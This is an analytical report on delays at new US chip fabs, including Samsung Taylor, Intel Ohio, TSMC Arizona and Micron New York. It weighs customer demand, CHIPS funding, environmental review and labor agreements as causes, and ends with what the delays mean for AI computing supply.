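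Reports from 2026 disagree about when production starts at Samsung's Texas fab. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reported in July that production would begin soon, and *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that it was under way by September. But in November Samsung was still installing and testing equipment and might start trial runs in mid-to-late December, according to *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026). The newest report, *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), puts full-scale production in early 2027. The September report may have counted early test work as production. Early 2027 is the better estimate for volume production.

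Micron's two rows are the least certain. In its 2022 announcement for New York, Micron promised output only in the second half of the decade. The Congressional Research Service gives 2028 as the earlier opening date. For Idaho, Micron first said that cleanroom space would open from 2025, and in December 2025 it said it expected the first wafers by mid-2027. A cleanroom opens before a fab makes its first wafers, so the true slip is probably less than two years.

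Intel's Fab 62 has no firm date in the table because it is still receiving its machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Intel announced Fab 62 together with the neighboring Fab 52 and planned to have both running in 2024. Fab 52 opened in October 2025, about a year late.

The eight fabs with a specific first production date have slipped by a median of about 24 months. About half of them have slipped by at least 60 percent of the time their owners originally allowed between announcement and production. Only one in five of the rail projects used as a stand-in for fabs overran by that much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fabs, because the rail projects were measured from a later stage of planning. Readers of press releases still need it, because most forecasts use the first announced date.

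Only two of those eight fabs have reached volume production, both in the year promised. That is partly because the late fabs are still unfinished, so looking only at completed projects would give the false impression that American fabs open on time. The delays for the other six are based on current plans and could grow.

### Waiting for customers

Intel chose the longest delay in the table. In February 2025 it moved the opening of its Ohio fab to 2030 or later, citing the "needs of our business and broader market demand". Intel had signed its final CHIPS award three months earlier, so it was no longer waiting for a federal funding decision. That July the company told local media that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

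*Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that Intel still calls the Ohio campus a "critical part" of its manufacturing strategy and continues to adjust the timeline to customer demand. By October 2026, crews had installed a major structural truss. Intel plans to finish building the first factory in 2030 and the second in 2031. The first could start operating in 2030 or 2031.

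Delaying a fab that has no customers makes financial sense because most of its cost is machines that lose value quickly. Samsung writes off its equipment over five years, according to EconoTimes. On that schedule, $15 billion of machines would reduce reported profit by $3 billion a year, whether or not anyone bought the chips. A company unsure of demand can finish the building, hold off on the machines, and keep the option of opening later.

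Samsung's delay in Texas looks like a case of this. The company first postponed full-scale production in December 2023, from 2024 to 2025, and some industry media suggested that it was waiting for its CHIPS award. The final award came in December 2024, but the fab will reach full production about two years after that. If money had been the main obstacle, the fab should have moved faster once the award was final.

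The Taylor fab gained a major customer in July 2025, when Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla through 2033. By July 2026 Samsung had finished its design work on a self-driving chip for Tesla, and a Samsung engineer said the Taylor fab would make it. The timing fits a shortage of customers better than a shortage of cash, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Samsung may also have needed the time to get its newest manufacturing process working.

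Demand can also bring a fab's production date forward. In December 2022, TSMC announced that its second Arizona fab would start production in 2026. In January 2024 it postponed the start by at least a year, and by its federal award that November, the date was 2028. In July 2025 the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the building was complete and that TSMC was working to bring production forward by several quarters (TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025)). In January 2026 he moved the date to the second half of 2027 and said that American customers had urged the company to hurry (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)). The target is now the third quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026)).

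*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) puts the start of equipment installation at the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026, at least 14 months after Wei called construction complete. Wei probably meant that the structure was complete, in which case crews spent part of that time fitting out the cleanroom. Even so, the length of the gap suggests that something other than the pace of building work kept the fab from opening in 2026. TSMC also says that equipment is in short supply.

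Intel has much less room to speed up than TSMC. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, reports that Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Intel has not moved its Ohio date earlier in response. TSMC could move its schedule up by most of a year because it had a finished building ready for tools, while Intel was still erecting the steel frame. An owner can quickly decide to slow a fab down, but once construction has fallen behind, a decision to speed it up takes years to produce any chips.

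### Waiting for federal money

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. The Department of Commerce announced its first preliminary agreement in December 2023 and its first final award in September 2024. The largest chipmakers, TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung, received their final awards between mid-November and late December 2024, 27 or 28 months after the act became law. One applicant said that year that getting the money had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected".

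Some companies began planning around the subsidy well before it existed. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chipmakers started hiring in anticipation of federal money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021. Six months later, local media reported that it was waiting for the CHIPS Act to pass before submitting construction plans. The company had given no production date, so it is unknown how many months the wait added to the schedule.

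In January 2024, while negotiating its award with the Commerce Department, TSMC named uncertainty about the award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab. The claim is plausible because a grant can change which projects are worth building, and a company that starts early risks weakening its case for needing help. But an applicant that is still negotiating also has an obvious reason to blame slow payments. Samsung was negotiating too when the press linked its postponement to the subsidy.

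Events after the awards are more informative than the companies' earlier statements. TSMC's award listed 2028 for the second fab, so signing it did not restore the original schedule. TSMC moved the date up only in 2025, and it credited its customers for the change.

Texas Instruments broke ground in Sherman in May 2022, before the CHIPS Act became law, and had no preliminary agreement for a grant until August 2024. The fab began production in December 2025, within the promised year. This shows that a company confident in its market could build first and collect the grant later. It is weak evidence of how fast TSMC or Samsung could have built, because Texas Instruments makes analog and other relatively simple chips, which do not need the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading-edge fabs use.

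As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 12 companies that had preliminary agreements but still no final award on the public record. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, appear in GAO's list of awards made by mid-July. The others are mostly smaller firms, which may find it harder than TSMC to start building with their own money.

### Permits and environmental review

Micron's planned fab in Clay, New York, is the clearest case of environmental review delaying a large project. The project still needed a review despite the 2024 exemption for certain CHIPS-funded projects, because Micron planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Micron reportedly pushed back its timeline after federal officials commented on its plans to limit the environmental damage. The environmental statement with the new dates came out in November 2025, about three years after Micron announced the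 project.

Micron planned to begin construction in 2024 but started in January 2026. If the planned start was mid-2024, starting late accounts for about 18 months of the 26-month delay in opening. The other eight months come from allowing more time to build the fab and prepare it to open.

The review probably caused much of the late start, but it's hard to say how much. Micron had no final CHIPS award until December 2024, so it might not have started construction that year even with its permits. The company told local media that it had based the new timeline on how long other fabs had taken, including TSMC's in Arizona. This is a crude form of reference class forecasting, based on very few fabs, but it may have made the new date more realistic than the old one. Onondaga County blamed "labor and supply chain shortages" instead, but it supported the project and handled local permits, so it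 had little reason to blame permitting.

Micron may also have chosen to spend its money first on a fab that could start production sooner. GAO describes an unnamed company that delayed the completion of two projects by two years so that it could add a third in a different location, where it could start production sooner. This fits Micron, which announced a second new Idaho fab in June 2025 and planned to start production there before opening its first New York fab. If GAO means Micron, the New York delay was partly a choice. That is compatible with the wetlands review also causing delay, since a site held up in review is a good candidate to build second.

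Since work began, Micron has faced legal challenges and requests for more binding promises about the project's environmental effects. One community group wants the company to replace the wetlands it clears and to protect workers and residents from toxic chemicals. These disputes had not stopped construction by July 2026, when crews poured the first concrete ahead of the revised schedule. The early foundation work is a good sign, but it is weak evidence that the fab will open on schedule four years later.

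Local opposition may also have delayed a packaging plant, which assembles finished chips into the parts that go into computers. Amkor Technology moved its planned plant to another site in Peoria, Arizona, and its production date slipped from 2027 to 2028. According to one media report, residents had worried that industrial chemicals would get through sewage treatment and reach farms and drinking water. The city government attributed the move to market demand and a larger project. If Amkor needed more land anyway, the objections may have added little to the delay.

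### Too few skilled workers

TSMC announced in July 2023 that its first Arizona fab would begin production in 2025 instead of 2024, and blamed a shortage of qualified installers. Its dispute with local unions over bringing in workers from Taiwan lasted until December 2023.

The fab started production earlier than TSMC had warned. TSMC says that high-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, with a yield comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan. Apple's orders support the claim of high-volume production. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

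So the shortage delayed the fab by less than TSMC implied in its 2023 announcement. TSMC's first target was 2024, with no month specified. The fab was nine or more months late if TSMC meant the beginning of that year, and on time if it meant the end. The extra installers from Taiwan may have saved some months. TSMC may also have chosen a cautious date in 2023 to avoid announcing a second delay.

The effect of a labor shortage on a fab's schedule is hard to measure. A shortage can delay a project directly, as TSMC said it did, or lead a company to allow more time from the start, as Micron may have done in New York. The shortage in Arizona is unlikely to ease soon. TSMC's expansion there should involve 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers, according to EconoTimes, and Intel is installing machines in the same metropolitan area.

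TSMC still promises production at its third Arizona fab by the end of the decade, the date in its federal award. Chen reports that equipment installation should start in September 2027. Production could begin in the second half of 2028 if installation goes as quickly as TSMC plans for the second fab, or in the second half of 2029 if it takes two years, as it did at the first. Either would meet the promise, so the public date appears to include some slack.

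Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that the third fab would start receiving equipment later that year. If that was right, installation has slipped by about a year. More likely, the report confused the third fab with the second, which received equipment in late 2026.

### Chosen and forced delays

The Congressional Research Service groups the reasons for delay under federal funding, labor, customer demand and environmental review, but doesn't estimate how much delay each one caused. The table allows a rough estimate, with delays that total about 186 months if Intel's Ohio fab is counted as 66 months late and Fab 62 as 24.

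Intel's Ohio fab, Samsung's Texas fab and TSMC's second Arizona fab account for about 112 of those months, or 60 percent. All three companies could probably have built sooner if they had been willing to spend without a firm customer or a signed award. Micron's New York fab accounts for another 26 months, or 14 percent. Its wetlands review was an obstacle that the company could not remove by spending more.

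Intel's Fab 62 and Micron's Idaho fab account for the remaining 48 months of delay, and neither company gave a clear reason. Weak demand is a likely cause at both. Memory prices fell sharply in the months after Micron announced the Idaho fab, and the company moved the date for first wafers slightly earlier in late 2025, when AI companies were buying all the memory they could get. Intel was cutting its spending on new fabs while Fab 62 was unfinished.

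This division depends on a judgment about what counts as a choice. A company that waits for a subsidy is free to start without it, but the government created the reason to wait by promising money and then taking more than two years to award it. For a forecaster, it is useful to separate delays that would shrink if demand rose from those that would not. TSMC sped up its second fab when customers asked for more chips, whereas a review of 200 acres of wetlands would have taken about as long regardless of demand for memory.

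A company's decision to delay a fab can also conceal slow construction. Nobody can know whether Intel could have met its original date in Ohio, because the company stopped trying to meet it. Its contractors might have faced the same shortage of installers as TSMC, which would have made the fab late anyway, though surely by less than five years.

Commerce has less control over delays that companies choose than Congress intended. The act's penalty for missed completion dates seems meant for delays like a decision to wait for customers. Yet Intel, which chose the longest delay, has not been subject to that penalty since Commerce amended its award in August 2025.

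### Why the federal audit looks better

GAO's August 2026 audit gives a much more favorable picture than the table. By April 2026, companies with CHIPS awards had completed 24 project milestones, about half on or before the anticipated date and all by their contractual deadlines. Of the 125 milestones in progress, nine had passed their anticipated dates, but none had reached its contractual deadline.

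Each award has three kinds of date. The anticipated date is when the company expects to finish a milestone, and there is no penalty for missing it. The due date is the deadline for receiving the payment attached to that milestone. The clawback date applies to the whole project, and if the company misses it, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid. Companies can therefore meet every due date they negotiated and still build more slowly than they planned.

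Counting unfinished milestones that were already overdue lowers the on-time share. If about 12 of the 24 completed milestones were on time and nine unfinished ones were overdue, then about 12 of 33 met their anticipated dates, a little over a third. This figure is approximate because a few milestones had no date to compare with.

A bigger limitation is that companies agreed to these dates after the early delays. NIST's summary of the award TSMC signed in November 2024 describes the first Arizona fab as on track to start production in the first half of 2025. TSMC says it was already producing in volume in the fourth quarter of 2024. The summary gives 2028 for the second fab. If production there begins in the third quarter of 2027, it will be more than a year later than TSMC first announced but still count as most of a year early under the federal schedule.

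Samsung had also postponed its Texas fab a year before it signed its award. The audit omits delays that companies announced before signing, so it understates how far the projects have fallen behind their original plans.

Later changes had a similar effect. The company that moved two projects back by two years also got new anticipated, due and clawback dates for them, so those projects can count as on schedule again. GAO left Intel's six projects out of its milestone analysis because Commerce had removed their remaining milestones, so the audit doesn't cover the latest fab in the table. It also doesn't cover seven of the newest projects, because Commerce funded them after the auditors' cutoff.

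Most of the difficult work remains. The 24 completed milestones are about 16 percent of the 149 GAO examined and are probably mostly early steps, since companies complete construction before they install equipment and reach minimum production levels. The last project is due to finish in 2033. A company can meet every construction milestone and still fall behind when it installs tools, as TSMC feared it would in 2023.

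Companies may also be getting more careful about promising production dates. In 2020, TSMC named a production year for its first Arizona fab before breaking ground. When it broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab in December 2026, it gave no production date.

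## How much of the cost and delay of new fabs comes from labor agreements?

Project labor agreements (PLAs) probably account for very little of the delay at American fabs. A PLA's likely effect on a fab's total cost ranges from a 1 percent saving to a 2 percent increase. The fabs with PLAs are running later than the others, but weak demand and a wetlands review explain most of the difference. Shortages of skilled workers have caused more trouble than PLAs, though they also explain only a small part of the delay.

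### Which fabs have a PLA

Micron signed project labor agreements (PLAs) for its fabs in New York and Idaho, each the largest in its state's history, according to the White House's *President Biden Announces up to $6.1 Billion Preliminary Agreement with Micron* (2024). CHIPS for America's *Micron Community Impact Report* (2024) lists both agreements among Micron's commitments and names Exyte as the general contractor in Idaho.

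Intel's Ohio fab almost certainly has a project labor agreement (PLA) too, although official and union sources describe it differently. CHIPS for America's *Intel Community Impact Report* (2024) says that Intel's contractor, Bechtel, signed a PLA with North America's Building Trades Unions, the national federation of construction unions. The White House's *President Biden Announces up to $8.5 Billion Preliminary Agreement with Intel* (2024) names the state building trades as the signatory. The Columbus/Central Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council's *Construction workers bring Phase I of Intel project out of the ground* (2023) calls it a National Construction Agreement, "similar to a Project Labor Agreement". All three probably describe the same document.

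Intel lists no project labor agreement for its Arizona site, but most of the construction workers there belong to unions. The company promised the Commerce Department that it would try to have registered apprentices make up 15 percent of the construction workforce.

TSMC made a firmer version of the same promise, "at least 15%", according to CHIPS for America's *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024). Samsung promised to try for 15%, according to CHIPS for America's *Samsung Community Impact Report* (2024). Texas Instruments promised only to try to use apprentices, with no target, according to CHIPS for America's *Texas Instruments Community Impact Report* (2024). None of the three reports mentions a PLA. Commerce had encouraged PLAs and publicized the ones at Micron and Intel, so it would probably have mentioned others.

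Union contractors can work on a site without a PLA, so the lack of one doesn't make the Texas fabs open shop. Ben Brubeck of Associated Builders and Contractors said many open-shop firms had received contracts for CHIPS fabs or their supporting infrastructure, according to ENR's *ABC Hopes Trump CHIPS Act Changes Open More Contracts to Members*. He also complained that politics was pushing open-shop firms out.

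| Fab | Labor arrangement | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Ohio, first fab | PLA, or a very similar national agreement | 60 to 72 |
| Micron New York, first fab | PLA | 26 |
| Micron Idaho, first new fab | PLA | About 24 |
| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | Mostly union crews, no PLA listed | 24 or more |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Union and non-union crews, no PLA | 0 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Union and non-union crews, no PLA | 14 |
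| Samsung Taylor, Texas | No PLA listed, crews unknown | 32 |
| Texas Instruments Sherman, first fab | No PLA listed, crews unknown | 0 |

### Why the fabs with PLAs are later

The three fabs with PLAs are on average 39 months behind their first announced dates, compared with 14 months for the other five. That gap could easily be a coincidence. Of the 56 ways to pick three of these eight fabs, five produce a gap at least as large, so one would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence for a link between PLAs and delay, because the eight fabs belong to only five companies and Micron owns two of the three with PLAs.

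The owners' circumstances explain most of the gap. Intel attributes its delay of about 66 months in Ohio to business needs and weak demand. Micron started work in New York about 18 months late, after a long environmental review. It had its project labor agreement by April 2024, more than 20 months before construction began, so negotiating the agreement did not delay the start. The electricians' union, IBEW, says local union leaders had to make their case for the work in secret because a leak could have ended the project.

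That leaves eight months of delay in New York and 24 in Idaho that a PLA could conceivably explain, or 17 percent of the 186 months at all eight fabs. The true share is probably much smaller. Micron based its longer New York schedule partly on TSMC's experience in Arizona, where there was no PLA, and the Idaho delay followed a collapse in memory prices.

A PLA could also have saved time that these figures don't show. Micron's New York fab might have been 29 months late without one, for example. To see whether so few fabs could reveal such an effect, suppose the slips in each group vary as much as they do across all eight fabs, with a standard deviation *s* of 21 months. The number of fabs needed in each group to detect a difference of *d* months, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of success, is roughly

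$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

A project labor agreement (PLA) seems likely to save at most three months on a 36-month build. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 770 fabs with PLAs and 770 without, but VerWey's worldwide record has only 635 fabs. With three fabs in one group and five in the other, the comparison could reliably detect an effect only if a PLA changed the schedule by at least three and a half years.

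Researchers could reduce the required number by adjusting for demand, permits, the type of chip and the owner's experience. But there are almost as many of these differences as there are fabs. Bechtel is building Intel's Ohio fab and has had the contract for Micron's New York fab since June 2026 (Quirke, 2026, *Bechtel to build $100bn semiconductor plant, biggest in US*). If both projects went badly, it would be hard to tell whether the labor agreement or the contractor was responsible.

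Intel is the only company with fabs in both groups, but comparing its sites doesn't help much. Its Arizona fabs are on a campus where it has built for decades, while Ohio is a new site that Intel deliberately slowed.

Actual construction times would be a better test than schedule slips, but no fab with a known PLA has opened. Texas Instruments says in *Sherman, Texas* that its first fab there took three and a half years from groundbreaking to production. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about as long. Intel's Fab 52, built mainly by union crews, took a little over four years, based on dates in Wu and Liu's *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study. These three fabs show how long construction can take without a PLA.

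### The dispute at TSMC Arizona

TSMC's conflict with Arizona's building unions is the best-documented case of a chipmaker refusing a project labor agreement (PLA). The company wanted to choose its own contractors and bring in specialists from Taiwan, while the unions wanted a binding agreement that would give their members the work.

TSMC began construction in April 2021. Two years later it had not signed a deal with the unions, and its contractors relied heavily on non-union workers, according to Harris (2023). Aaron Butler, president of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, said the parking lot was full of cars from Louisiana and Texas. He had managed to get one video call with a TSMC executive, which he called "the iciest meeting I've ever been in". The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, reports that TSMC rejected a project labor agreement (PLA). The unions argued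 that signing one would have given them more reason to train new members for the site.

Safety became part of the dispute in June 2023. Local labor representatives told The American Prospect (2023) that at least two construction workers had died at the site. According to several of the magazine's sources, a non-union worker removed the guard from a grinder, which slipped and cut an artery in his leg. Butler wrote to the White House that the man bled to death before medical help arrived and that another worker died of a drug overdose in a portable toilet. TSMC denied that anyone had died and said there had been no work-related fatalities. The company might not have counted an overdose as work-related, but its denial contradicts the account of the grinder accident.

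On TSMC's July 20 earnings call (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023), the company's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors there was "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" who could install equipment in a chip factory. He said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers "for a short period of time", and that production would slip to 2025.

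The pipefitters' union in Phoenix, Arizona Pipe Trades 469, started a petition asking members of Congress to block the technicians' visas. It said TSMC planned to bring more than 800 foreign workers, according to Razdan in the *South China Morning Post*. That would be about 8 percent of the 10,000 or so people who can work on a large fab site in a day, but potentially a large share of those installing tools.

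Butler replied in a newspaper column that Arizona workers had built fabs for Intel for 40 years and that the unions had supplied all the labor TSMC requested. He accused the company of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. The American Prospect (2023) reported that members of the pipefitters' local had also worked on fabs in Ireland and Israel.

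Both sides could have been right about the number of workers, because a site can be short of workers even when unions fill every request they receive, if its contractors recruit mostly elsewhere. Liu's claim was also narrower than the one Butler answered. Arizona clearly had people who could build a fab, but TSMC needed people who could install its particular machines, and much of that experience was in Taiwan.

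The accusation about pay is less convincing. TSMC was seeking a CHIPS award, whose prevailing-wage rule sets a minimum for covered construction work regardless of the worker's nationality. TSMC would also have had to pay for foreign workers' travel and housing. Getting the tools running sooner was probably worth far more to TSMC than any savings on wages.

Weak demand gave TSMC another reason to accept a delay in mid-2023. On the same call, it forecast that its revenue for the year would fall by about 10 percent in dollars, and it cut planned capital spending to near the bottom of its earlier range. Customers were still working through unsold chips. Opening the fab late would have cost TSMC less then than it would now, though this does not show that Liu exaggerated the shortage.

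TSMC may also have made its own recruiting harder. Union representatives told The American Prospect that Intel and TSMC offered union electricians the same wages and benefits but that Intel treated people better. If so, electricians who could work at either site had a reason to choose Intel's. The representatives were in a dispute with TSMC, so their comparison may be biased.

### What the December 2023 agreement changed

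TSMC and the trades council announced an agreement on December 6, 2023. It cooled some of the tension, according to Wiles (2023), in *Taiwan Semiconductor, union officials reach workplace agreement on staffing, safety*. The joint statement, published in GPEC's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023), has four parts:

- The unions intend to recruit enough skilled workers for TSMC's contractors, and TSMC will help develop union training programs.
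- TSMC will share safety assessments, audits, incident records and improvement plans with the unions.
- TSMC will focus on hiring in the United States, but it or its suppliers may use foreign workers with specialized experience.
- A joint committee will meet every quarter, and one meeting a year will forecast how many workers the site needs.

The parties called this agreement a "framework for cooperation", and it was not a PLA. None of its published terms bans strikes or lockouts, sends disputes to binding arbitration, sets wages, requires contractors to use hiring halls, or binds every contractor on the site. TSMC's federal award a year later still listed no PLA.

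The unions gained information about safety and a regular way to raise problems, while TSMC could still choose contractors and bring in specialists. In July Liu had complained that there were too few skilled workers, but in December the president of TSMC Arizona said union members had "the critical skills necessary" to complete both fabs.

The agreement did not end the shortage. When TSMC postponed its second fab six weeks later, Liu cited a continuing lack of skilled workers and trouble securing federal money, according to Construction Dive. TSMC later accepted more safety conditions in its CHIPS award. It agreed to set up a safety committee of workers and managers, and it joined a state program that lets worker representatives accompany safety inspectors on site.

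Fortune (2023) reports that TSMC originally hoped to start production at the first fab by late 2024. If so, the fab opened on time despite the problems of 2023, and refusing a PLA delayed it little or not at all relative to TSMC's own plan. The fab could still have opened earlier with a PLA if the unions had trained installers from the start, as they say they would have.

The Taiwanese technicians, the December agreement and some slack in the revised schedule could each have helped TSMC beat its 2025 date, but the order of events isn't enough to tell which of them did. Still, the case shows that an owner can bring a leading-edge fab into production without a strike ban or a hiring-hall requirement, even after a bitter public fight with the local unions.

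### What a PLA adds to a $20 billion fab

A PLA raises the cost of construction, not the price of the machines, so its effect on the whole fab is

$$\text{added share of total cost} = \text{building share} \times \text{PLA premium}$$

A reasonable estimate of the building's share of a leading-edge fab's cost is 25 percent, the middle of the range that Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz gives. At that share, Ward's premiums of 14.5 and 21 percent for Los Angeles apartments would add $725 million and $1.05 billion to a $20 billion fab, or 3.6 and 5.3 percent. At 30 percent, the top of his range, they would add $870 million and $1.26 billion, or 4.4 and 6.3 percent.

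The premiums are also percentages of different costs. The 14.5 percent premium is a share of construction cost, so it can be applied directly to the cost of a fab's building. Ward found a 21 percent premium twice, in 2021 from an alternative model of construction cost and in 2024 as an increase in total development cost.

The 2024 figure of 21 percent is an increase in total development cost, so it has to be converted before it is applied to a building's construction cost. Ward's first estimate was 14.5 percent of construction cost, or about 9 percent of development cost, which implies that construction made up about 62 percent of the total. If the whole 21 percent increase came from construction, construction costs must have risen by 34 percent. Applying 21 percent to the full $20 billion would be a worse mistake than applying it unconverted to the building, because the $20 billion includes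 $15 billion of chipmaking machines, and apartments contain nothing comparable.

| Evidence | Premium on the building | Added cost if building is 20% of the fab | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues, union labor on industrial projects | −4% | −$160 million | −$200 million | −$240 million |
| No effect | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Forecast for hospitals where unions are weak | 9% | $360 million | $450 million | $540 million |
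| Ward 2021, main estimate | 14.5% | $580 million | $725 million | $870 million |
| Ward 2021, alternative model | 21% | $840 million | $1.05 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Ward 2024, converted to construction cost | 34% | $1.36 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.04 billion |

In the first four rows of the 25 percent column, the change in the fab's cost ranges from a 1 percent saving to a 3.6 percent increase. The most plausible values go no higher than the hospital forecast, a 2.3 percent increase, because hospitals resemble fabs more than apartments do.

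The 4 percent saving refers to the total cost of industrial projects, including their equipment. Applying it to a whole fab would produce a saving of $800 million, which is far too optimistic because union crews can't make a lithography machine cheaper. Applying it only to the building is more cautious but may leave out some savings on tool installation. A premium could likewise cost more than the table shows if the owner counts the work of connecting the tools as part of the tools' cost.

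Micron planned to invest $50 billion in New York and Idaho by 2030, with up to $6.1 billion in federal grants. If a quarter of the investment went into buildings, its two project labor agreements could save as much as $500 million or add as much as $1.1 billion. The largest increase would equal 18 percent of the maximum grants. Micron signed the agreements voluntarily, so it presumably expected them to be worth the money because they would secure workers or help its grant application.

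### How much does the labor shortage explain?

The most widely quoted forecast of a chip labor shortage mostly concerns workers other than those who build fabs. In July 2026, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey and industry groups warned that a shortage of skilled workers could delay construction of new fabs, according to The Star's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* (2026). The report estimated that the industry would need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030 and fall short by 127,000 to 157,000.

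Those 189,000 workers are 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists, according to In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*. They do not include electricians or pipefitters. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* treats construction workers as a separate group with its own training system. A shortage of engineers could delay volume production by slowing yield improvements, but a PLA with building unions would not relieve that shortage.

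Employment data are better evidence about the building trades. Wu and Liu estimated how much the TSMC and Intel projects raised construction employment in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. They compared the county with a weighted average of similar counties that had no large chip investment, choosing the weights so that the average closely followed Maricopa's employment before TSMC broke ground in 2021.

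From then until the end of 2025, employment averaged 33 percent above the comparison at nonresidential builders and 13 percent above it at building equipment contractors, which include electrical and plumbing firms. The two differences add up to about 9,700 extra jobs. The estimate depends on Maricopa having recovered from the pandemic much as the other counties did, and it leaves out firms that specialize in foundations and structural steel.

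If each of those 9,700 people worked 160 hours a month for 57 months, they supplied about 88 million hours. A large fab takes 30 million to 40 million hours, so this was enough labor for roughly two and a half fabs. During those years, crews finished one fab each for TSMC and Intel and did much of the work on a second for each. Employers therefore found about as many extra workers as the projects needed, in a county where neither chipmaker is known to have had a PLA.

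The effect looks much smaller across the country. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) compared 149 counties that already had chip plants with counties that had other high-tech industries. It found 132 to 155 extra nonresidential construction jobs per county, or about 20,000 to 23,000 in all. Most of those counties have no project like TSMC's, so the average doesn't show how concentrated the demand is. Some of the workers may also have come from the comparison counties, in which case the national increase was smaller.

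Neither study measures a shortage directly. A large rise in employment shows that employers eventually found people, but not how long they waited or whether the new workers could weld high-purity gas lines. A county can gain thousands of construction workers and still lack a few hundred experienced installers when the machines arrive, which is close to what Liu described in 2023.

Still, scarcity can't explain most of the delay at American fabs. McFadden and colleagues found that shortages delayed industrial projects by 6 percent, which would add about two months to a 36-month build, but the typical American fab is two years late. Scarcity probably matters more for cost and for the longer schedules owners now set from the start.

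Labor scarcity also makes PLAs look worse than they are. Owners have the most reason to sign one where they doubt they can find enough workers, and projects in those places would tend to run late even without one. Phoenix has had fab builders for decades, but Syracuse and the rural county east of Columbus where Intel is building do not have a comparable workforce. The owners at those two sites signed agreements with the unions.

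### Does a PLA ease the shortage or worsen it?

A PLA can bring workers to a region that lacks them. In Ohio, the local union council planned to staff Intel's site with its own members, members of other councils in the state and "union travelers from other states". The council expected the project to create at least 7,000 jobs for union members. Intel could have hired non-union firms that also move crews around the country, as TSMC's contractors did. But the best pipefitters and electricians for a fab may be union members, and McFadden and colleagues found that union projects ran short of skilled workers less often.

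But moving workers does not increase their number. Micron expects 4,500 construction jobs in New York and 4,500 in Idaho, in addition to Intel's in Ohio. If all three projects peaked together, their PLAs would commit the unions to filling about 16,000 jobs, many in the same few trades. Hiring halls would then compete with one another, and with data centers, for the same members. Intel's delay in Ohio has made a simultaneous peak less likely for now.

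Training adds workers, but slowly. Micron's New York agreement includes a payment for every hour of craft work to a program that prepares people for apprenticeships. Bechtel and another contractor, Gilbane, are setting up a training center on Intel's Ohio site. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts when a company signs a PLA may not qualify until crews are installing the tools, or later.

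A PLA isn't necessary for this kind of training. If TSMC meets its 15 percent target, a site with 10,000 workers would have about 1,500 apprentices. The main advantage of a PLA is that it gives unions more confidence that the people they train will have jobs, as the Arizona unions argued in 2023.

A labor agreement can make a shortage worse if it keeps out workers who would otherwise come. The Louisiana and Texas license plates that Butler complained about at TSMC's site belonged to people who had traveled long distances to build a fab. A strict hiring-hall rule could have turned some of them away when TSMC was already short of labor. The risk is greatest in places like Idaho, where building unions are small and a non-union firm may employ the only experienced crew nearby. If the agreement tightly limits how many of its own workers such a firm may keep, it eases the shortage only if the unions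 can send more qualified people than the limit excludes.

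## What do fab schedules imply for forecasts of AI computing supply?

A delay at an American fab has little effect on the world's supply of AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a 5 percent loss sets supply back by about three weeks. If every new American fab opened a year late, world supply would run about a month behind. These fabs would matter far more if production stopped in Taiwan, where TSMC has over 90 percent of its capacity.

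### What limits the supply of AI chips

Compute supply is the total computing power of the AI chips produced in a period. Each chip combines three things from separate production lines. Its logic, the part that calculates, comes from leading-edge wafers. High-bandwidth memory, built from stacks of memory chips, feeds data to the logic. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for the data to move quickly. A given chip design needs all three in fixed proportions, so

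$$\text{compute supply} = \text{computing power per chip} \times \min\left(\frac{W}{w}, \frac{M}{m}, \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

Here *W*, *M* and *P* are the wafers, memory and packaging available for AI chips, and *w*, *m* and *p* are the amounts one chip needs. Whichever of the three is scarcest relative to what a chip needs limits how many chips can be made, so extra wafers add nothing if memory has run out. Electricity and data centers then limit how many finished chips customers can switch on.

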